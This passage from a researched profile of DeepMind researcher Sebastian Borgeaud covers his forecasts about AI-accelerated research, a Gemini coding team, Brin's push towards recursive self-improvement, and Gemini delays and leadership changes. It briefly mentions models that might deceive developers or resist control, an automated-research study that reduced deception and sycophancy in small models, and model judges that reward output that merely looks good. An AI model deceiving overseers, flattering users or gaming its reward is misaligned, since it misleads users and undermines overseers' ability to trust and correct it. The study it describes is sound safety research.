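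His answer concerns harmful content but not whether a capable model might deceive its developers or resist their control, which is what many researchers mean by the alignment problem. Borgeaud appears to have made no other public statement about AI risk, and none about how governments or companies should govern AI.

### Whether AI will do the research

Borgeaud expected AI to make his own team's work much faster, particularly during 2026, as models became able to carry out longer tasks on their own. He said much of a researcher's day goes into running and monitoring experiments and collecting and analysing the results, rather than the "interesting part" of forming hypotheses and designing new experiments. According to the podcast's notes, he expected the work to become faster but not automated.

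Eight months later, Anthropic had evidence that AI could also do some of the interesting part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

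That counts against any firm division in which machines run the experiments and people supply the ideas. But all ten failures were well understood and easy to measure, so the agents could repeatedly try something and check the score. Pretraining researchers have fewer chances to do this. A small experiment gives them a quick score, but they still have to judge whether the gain will hold on a far larger model that is too expensive to train twice.

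*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, found that AI was much weaker at judging research. They gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it.

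Borgeaud's prediction of faster research has held up better than the idea that forming hypotheses would remain a human task. His emphasis on research taste also looks sound so far, but the evidence comes from safety research, and nobody has published a similar test for pretraining at Gemini's scale.

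## The Gemini coding team and his current role

By April 2026, four months after the interview, Borgeaud had moved from pretraining to a coding "strike team" of researchers and engineers, which The Information described that month. Three unnamed sources told the outlet that he led the team, but only one said that Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved. Capital Brief and The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* both summarise that article, so neither confirms it independently.

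The team was formed partly because DeepMind's own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. Anthropic also appeared to rely more on AI for its own programming. Boris Cherny, who heads its coding tool Claude Code, said in January that Anthropic used AI to write "pretty much 100%" of its code. In February, Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that coding agents wrote around 50 per cent of Google's. The figures are hard to compare because Ashkenazi referred to coding agents, while Cherny's figure could also include code that engineers wrote with a few suggestions from a model.

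### Long programming tasks

The team concentrates on long, complex jobs, such as writing software from scratch. For these, a model has to work as an agent that opens and edits files, runs the program and uses the result to choose its next step.

The owner of an online shop might ask an agent, in one sentence, to let customers return goods. The agent then has to find the files that handle orders, payments and stock, and work out how a change in one affects the others. It also has to infer what the owner left out, such as whether returned goods go back on sale, because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

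Small error rates also compound over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. Agents can do better by running tests and fixing what they broke, so noticing a mistake is almost as useful as avoiding it.

Ordinary pretraining gives a model only some of these skills. Most public code is finished work, so it does not show how the programmer looked for bugs or abandoned bad fixes. Reinforcement learning can help, because a computer can run the model's finished program and reward the model if the program passes its tests. Borgeaud worked on reinforcement learning in his first years at DeepMind, but his team's methods are not public, so it is unclear how much he now draws on that experience.

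### Training on Google's private code

The Information's sources also said that Google was making more use of models trained on its internal code. This code looks very different from the public code that developers normally use to train coding agents. A model trained only on public code may write code that doesn't work with Google's own libraries and tools.

Google cannot release the models it trains this way, probably because language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text, which could let an outsider extract trade secrets or find security weaknesses.

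The internal models can still help Google improve the public ones. If they save time for the engineers who build Gemini's training software, those engineers can try more ideas before the next release. Google could also have an internal model write practice problems for a public one, but it would have to make sure that the problems contained no private code. One risk is that a model may become much better at working on Google's code without becoming much better at working on customers' code.

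### Brin's aim of self-improving AI

Brin wrote in an internal memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code. He required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. The Decoder reported that Google also tracks and ranks its teams by how much they use an internal coding tool called Jetski.

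Borgeaud had mentioned use by DeepMind's own researchers as an informal sign of a good model. Such use is a much weaker sign once engineers have to use the tool and know the company is ranking their teams, since they may use it even where it doesn't help.

Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself. A strong coding agent, combined with AI that can solve maths problems and run experiments, could eventually automate much of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Cai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that at a town hall for hundreds of employees in April, Brin had urged DeepMind to move faster. One of Cai's sources said that Brin, who no longer holds an executive title, had used his influence as co-founder to direct resources towards recursive self-improvement, the point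 at which AI can improve without human intervention.

The idea is that an agent helps build a better model, which then makes a better agent. But the slowest part of the work limits how fast this cycle can go. If programming took up half of a research team's time, an agent that made it instantaneous would only double the team's speed, because the other half would take as long as before. This is a good reason to pair coding with mathematics and experiments, as Brin did. Experiments need chips, though, and two of Cai's sources said Google's computing capacity was limited.

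Brin's aim goes further than Borgeaud's forecast in December that AI would speed up research without automating it. Borgeaud does not appear to have commented publicly on the memo or the team's work.

### The reorganisation of mid-2026

Google soon reorganised the team, giving a formal structure to what was originally a short-term group, according to The Information, which cited people familiar with the changes. The team was also to work on abilities besides coding, such as creating presentations.

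The article describes the team as "months-old" and Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's chief executive, a post he gave up on 5 August. The reorganisation therefore probably happened between June and early August 2026.

An AI agent makes a presentation in much the same way as it programs. It reads through files, works out what someone wants and produces something over many steps. Anthropic had already used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, a tool that lets people who don't program hand over office work such as drafting documents. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a Fortune article on DeepMind's difficulties, Nolan (2026) gives Cowork as an example of how coding ability had come to matter in products for ordinary users.

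Training for the wider task is harder in one respect, because a computer can check whether a program gives the right output but has no equally simple test of whether a presentation is clear or persuasive. Developers have to use human judges, who are slow and expensive, or another model, which may reward slides that merely look good.

The reorganisation was meant to have the team change how Google trains its models. Some of that work may be in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers use selected data to strengthen particular abilities. For coding, this data could include records of an engineer finding a fault, changing several files and rerunning the tests.

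### Delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Gemini 3, whose pretraining Borgeaud had helped to lead, briefly put Google ahead of its competitors in November 2025. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro, the planned successor at the top of its range, in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. It was still unreleased on 10 August, when Nolan counted three missed deadlines. Two people told Cai that Google had delayed its new flagship by two months because the model trailed rivals in internal tests of coding and other abilities.

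Three DeepMind engineers said the delays happened because the company had not given coding enough priority. One of them told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. The engineer said that by the time a company notices such a mistake, months have passed and "now you have to play catch-up". Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had also left coding with fewer resources.

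By these accounts, Google's weakness in coding began more than six months before the first report of Borgeaud's team. The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro are also poor evidence of the team's performance, because Google unveiled the model only about a month after that report, and much of its training may have been over before the team could affect it.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing and that DeepMind was already working on the next generation. The spokesperson accepted that Google needed to improve in coding and agentic work, and said its teams were focused on this. Google declined to comment to Cai on the claims about computing capacity and disagreements, but chief executive Sundar Pichai had told financial analysts in July that the company would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease a shortage of its AI chips.

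Google was also losing experienced staff to Anthropic, the company it was trying to catch. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two London engineers who had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, left to join it. Nolan does not connect either of them with the coding team, so their departure may not have affected it directly. Google replied that people regularly move between technology companies.

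### Kavukcuoglu takes charge of DeepMind

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Kavukcuoglu would run the lab. Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and oversee Gemini model development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app. Pichai wrote that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve" but did not name coding.

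This gave Kavukcuoglu, who had reportedly been involved in the work of Borgeaud's team, the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. That could make it easier for the team to get staff and chips. But the change was smaller than it looked. Five of Cai's sources said he had already overseen model development for more than a year.

Some outsiders saw the move as a choice between research priorities. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes an X post by Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, saying that Google had to catch up on coding to be competitive. In Shipper's view, Hassabis thought other research, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, mattered more in the long term.

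Hassabis's priorities are probably not the main reason for Gemini's weakness in coding. Two of Cai's sources said that he had handed management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project began in 2023. Kavukcuoglu was therefore already in charge of the models for much of the time that, according to the engineers, Google was neglecting coding.

### Coding tests and Gemini 4

In August 2026, Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, told Nolan that Google's models significantly lagged their rivals on tests of coding agents. On Artificial Analysis's index of overall performance, Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

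Google said it had begun training Gemini 4, and Hassabis told employees on 5 August that work on the new models was making great progress. The coding team had existed for several months by then, so it had time to influence the models.

It is unknown how much Borgeaud's team contributed to Gemini 4. Test scores alone could not show this, because changes to pretraining or more computing power could equally raise them.

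### His position in December 2026

Borgeaud's job as of December 2026 is unconfirmed. The last dated report of his role, published by The Information in April, described him as the leader of the coding team. It is unconfirmed whether he kept that post after the later reorganisation. Neither Nolan nor Cai names him among the people who left DeepMind that summer, but this is weak evidence that he stayed, since both wrote mainly about the best-known departures.
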